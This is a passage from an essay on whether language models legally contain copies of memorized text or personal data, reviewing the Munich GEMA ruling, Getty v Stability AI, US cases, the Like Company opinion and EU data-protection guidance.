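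A copy in the weights would not always make the developer liable. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could dismiss the copy as trivial if safeguards made the text practically inaccessible, or excuse it as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

Lemley and Cooper still call the likely result unsatisfying as policy, and would prefer a rule based only on what models output. A company that publishes its weights would make a new copy of every memorized book with each download, while a company that keeps its model private would make far fewer, although the extra copies don't make open models more harmful. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which the *New York Times* has requested in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

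Developers argue that training leaves statistics rather than texts in a model. Anthropic wrote of "statistical correlations" when it opposed an injunction sought by music publishers. OpenAI told the Munich court that its models don't store particular training texts but reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. Lemley and Cooper accept that the statistical description is true but consider it too general to settle anything. If the probabilities at every step overwhelmingly favour the next word of a particular novel, those statistics contain the novel's wording.

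### The Munich and London rulings

The first major ruling against a developer over memorized text concerned song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorized the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls these acts memorization and regurgitation.

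The court rejected OpenAI's argument about statistics. According to CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were present only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could still reproduce them recognizably. Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of memorized tokens were "often close to 100%".

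The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that the court applied the exception to copies that the analysis requires, such as format conversions made while assembling the training data, but not to reproductions inside the model. According to Mondaq, the exception doesn't cover these reproductions because a memorized text serves no further purpose in the analysis and remains in the finished model.

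Critics have attacked both the evidence and the legal reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence concerned what users could get ChatGPT to output, and that the court relied on assumptions about what the weights contain. This describes the evidence fairly, but the objection is weak because if a model writes out long lyrics that were neither in the prompt nor on a page it had fetched, the information must have come from the weights. Researchers make the same inference in every extraction test.

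*Lost in (incidental) memorization* makes a stronger objection on legal grounds, arguing that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as if it were a fixed copy. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* describes the court's view as the prevailing one among German and international scholars. A minority, including Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine, thinks memorization falls outside the reproduction right because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters.

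The ruling isn't final. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, another law firm's commentary, reported that OpenAI would appeal, and Lemley and Cooper still described the ruling as under appeal in 2026. Härting's commentary also described as surprising the Munich judges' decision not to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to the judgment, the model's weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and a single image has only a limited effect on them. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

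The two courts considered different models, media and evidence, so both could be right about the facts. But a general account of how weights work can't show that a model has memorized nothing. Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, although most images leave no recoverable copy. A court could find out whether the model had memorized a particular photograph only by testing the model for that photograph.

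### The American cases

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, most of them about training. They report that no US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized. Some early plaintiffs claimed more broadly that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything used to train it. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that claim "nonsensical", and other courts have mostly rejected it too. Those rulings don't settle whether a model is a copy of the text it memorized. A claim based on memorization would cover only text that the model retained, while the broader claim would treat *Sandman Slim* and *Harry Potter* alike.

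In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use. He assumed, without examining whether it was true, that the models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, so the ruling isn't evidence about what the models contain. The plaintiffs didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing text. The ruling therefore suggests that memorization need not defeat a fair-use defence, at least if the text stays inside the system. The parties later settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

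In 2025, the court in the *New York Times* case refused to dismiss the claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's articles. This only let the claim proceed, and the main dispute was still undecided in early November 2026. How often ChatGPT recites articles in ordinary conversations matters to that claim and to the question of harm, but it is poor evidence of what the weights contain.

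### Text that a chatbot retrieves

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice is about copying from the context. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* reconstructs what probably happened with one article, published on July 21, 2023. A user who already knew the article named the website and asked for a summary, and the chatbot read the live page. The model had very probably not trained on the article, because it was new.

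Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and therefore advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. He added that, as a general rule, the text-mining exception allows developers to train language models on protected works.

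Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, also discusses the trained model itself, but as part of questions he considers hypothetical. He warns that some of his views on these questions are provisional, so they offer limited guidance for an appeal in the Munich case.

His advice on retrieved articles is more definite. Facts in the news are free for anyone to use, but a publisher's form of expression is not. Whether a chatbot infringes the publisher's reproduction right depends on two things:

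- whether it gained access to the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall
- whether its answer reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original

A chatbot can therefore infringe a publisher's rights by copying from its context, even if it has memorized nothing. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

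### Who is responsible for the output

Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken adequate measures to counter the copying credibly and effectively. The second condition gives companies a reason to build filters. It also suggests that a provider might not be liable for an occasional quotation that gets past a good filter.

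OpenAI argued in Munich that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court disagreed because the prompts were simple, and OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the models' design and the memorization. That reasoning is convincing when a user simply asks for a song's lyrics. It is less convincing when a user works around a refusal, as the researchers did to extract books from Claude and GPT-4.1. It is weaker still when the user pastes in the lyrics and asks for them back, because the provider's choice of training data then has nothing to do with the result.

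The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar distinction. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users about them if the model is open-source. The safeguard commitment concerns output, so a company could meet it with a filter and leave the text in the weights. It also covers only training content, so it wouldn't apply to an article that the model copied from a web page but had never trained on.

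### Personal data in the weights

Privacy regulators face a similar question about whether a model contains personal data. If it does, EU data-protection law applies to the model itself, including people's rights to have data corrected or erased. The law applies to the training data, prompts and outputs either way.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and abstract relationships between them. On this view, a company that only stores a model isn't processing personal data. The argument resembles the developers' position on copyright, and is similarly hard to reconcile with models that recite a real person's address.

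The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it has an insignificant likelihood both of letting somebody extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it and of revealing such data in response to queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

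This test is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright. The Board explicitly includes probabilistic extraction. Suppose a model gives somebody's private phone number once in a thousand attempts. Text this hard to extract might not count as a copy under the copyright test. But a program can easily send a thousand queries, so a regulator could hardly call the likelihood of extraction insignificant.

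The Board expects developers to document their precautions and to test their models against known attacks, including attempts to make them regurgitate or reconstruct training data. Differentially private training can help their case. An output filter may make leaks through queries less likely, but it doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, regulators can order the developer to erase the data or even the model. But if the developer then makes the model anonymous, the earlier violation shouldn't affect the model's later use. So developers have a strong legal reason to prove that they have removed personal data from the weights, not just stopped the model from outputting it.

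### What circuit evidence could add in court

No court appears to have relied on evidence about a model's circuits. The outputs were enough in the Munich case and probably will be in most others. Lemley and Cooper report that when models were tested on books published after their training, such as sequels to books they were trained on, their probability of producing a passage by chance was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶, far below the 10⁻³ threshold for extraction. With a gap that large and a short prompt, the output is enough to prove that the text came from the weights, without identifying the attention heads responsible.

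Evidence from inside the model would be more useful when a chatbot had both memorized an article and fetched it from the web. Which source the chatbot used would affect the remedy, because a provider can stop fetching a page but has to change the model or filter its output to stop it from reciting. Current methods of detecting the source are also least reliable in this case. A record of the prompt and the retrieved pages would show what text the model was given, but not whether it copied that text or recited the memorized version.

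A developer that is sued could also use circuit research, citing the gap-filling that Huang and colleagues found to argue that its model assembles text as it goes and doesn't retrieve a stored copy. This argument is limited because most of the recited tokens in that experiment did depend on training on the passages, and because copying even part of a work can infringe copyright.

Research that located a particular song in a model's weights would undermine the minority view that specific works can't be identified there. Lemley and Cooper say that researchers generally can't do this yet. The Munich court didn't require anyone to locate a song in the weights, so such research would matter only if a higher court adopted the minority view.

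According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter would address only the first part of the order. OpenAI could comply with the second part by moving the models abroad, but to keep them in Germany, it would have to prove that they no longer contained the lyrics, which would be difficult.

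A circuit study could show that an edit had changed the layers that seem to store a passage, but it couldn't rule out that the model could still produce the text another way, such as in response to the longer prompt that brought back the supposedly unlearned court notice. Repeated failure to extract the passage, including after fine-tuning, would be more persuasive evidence of removal. Retraining the model without the lyrics would be better still, provided that the developer also removed altered copies of them.
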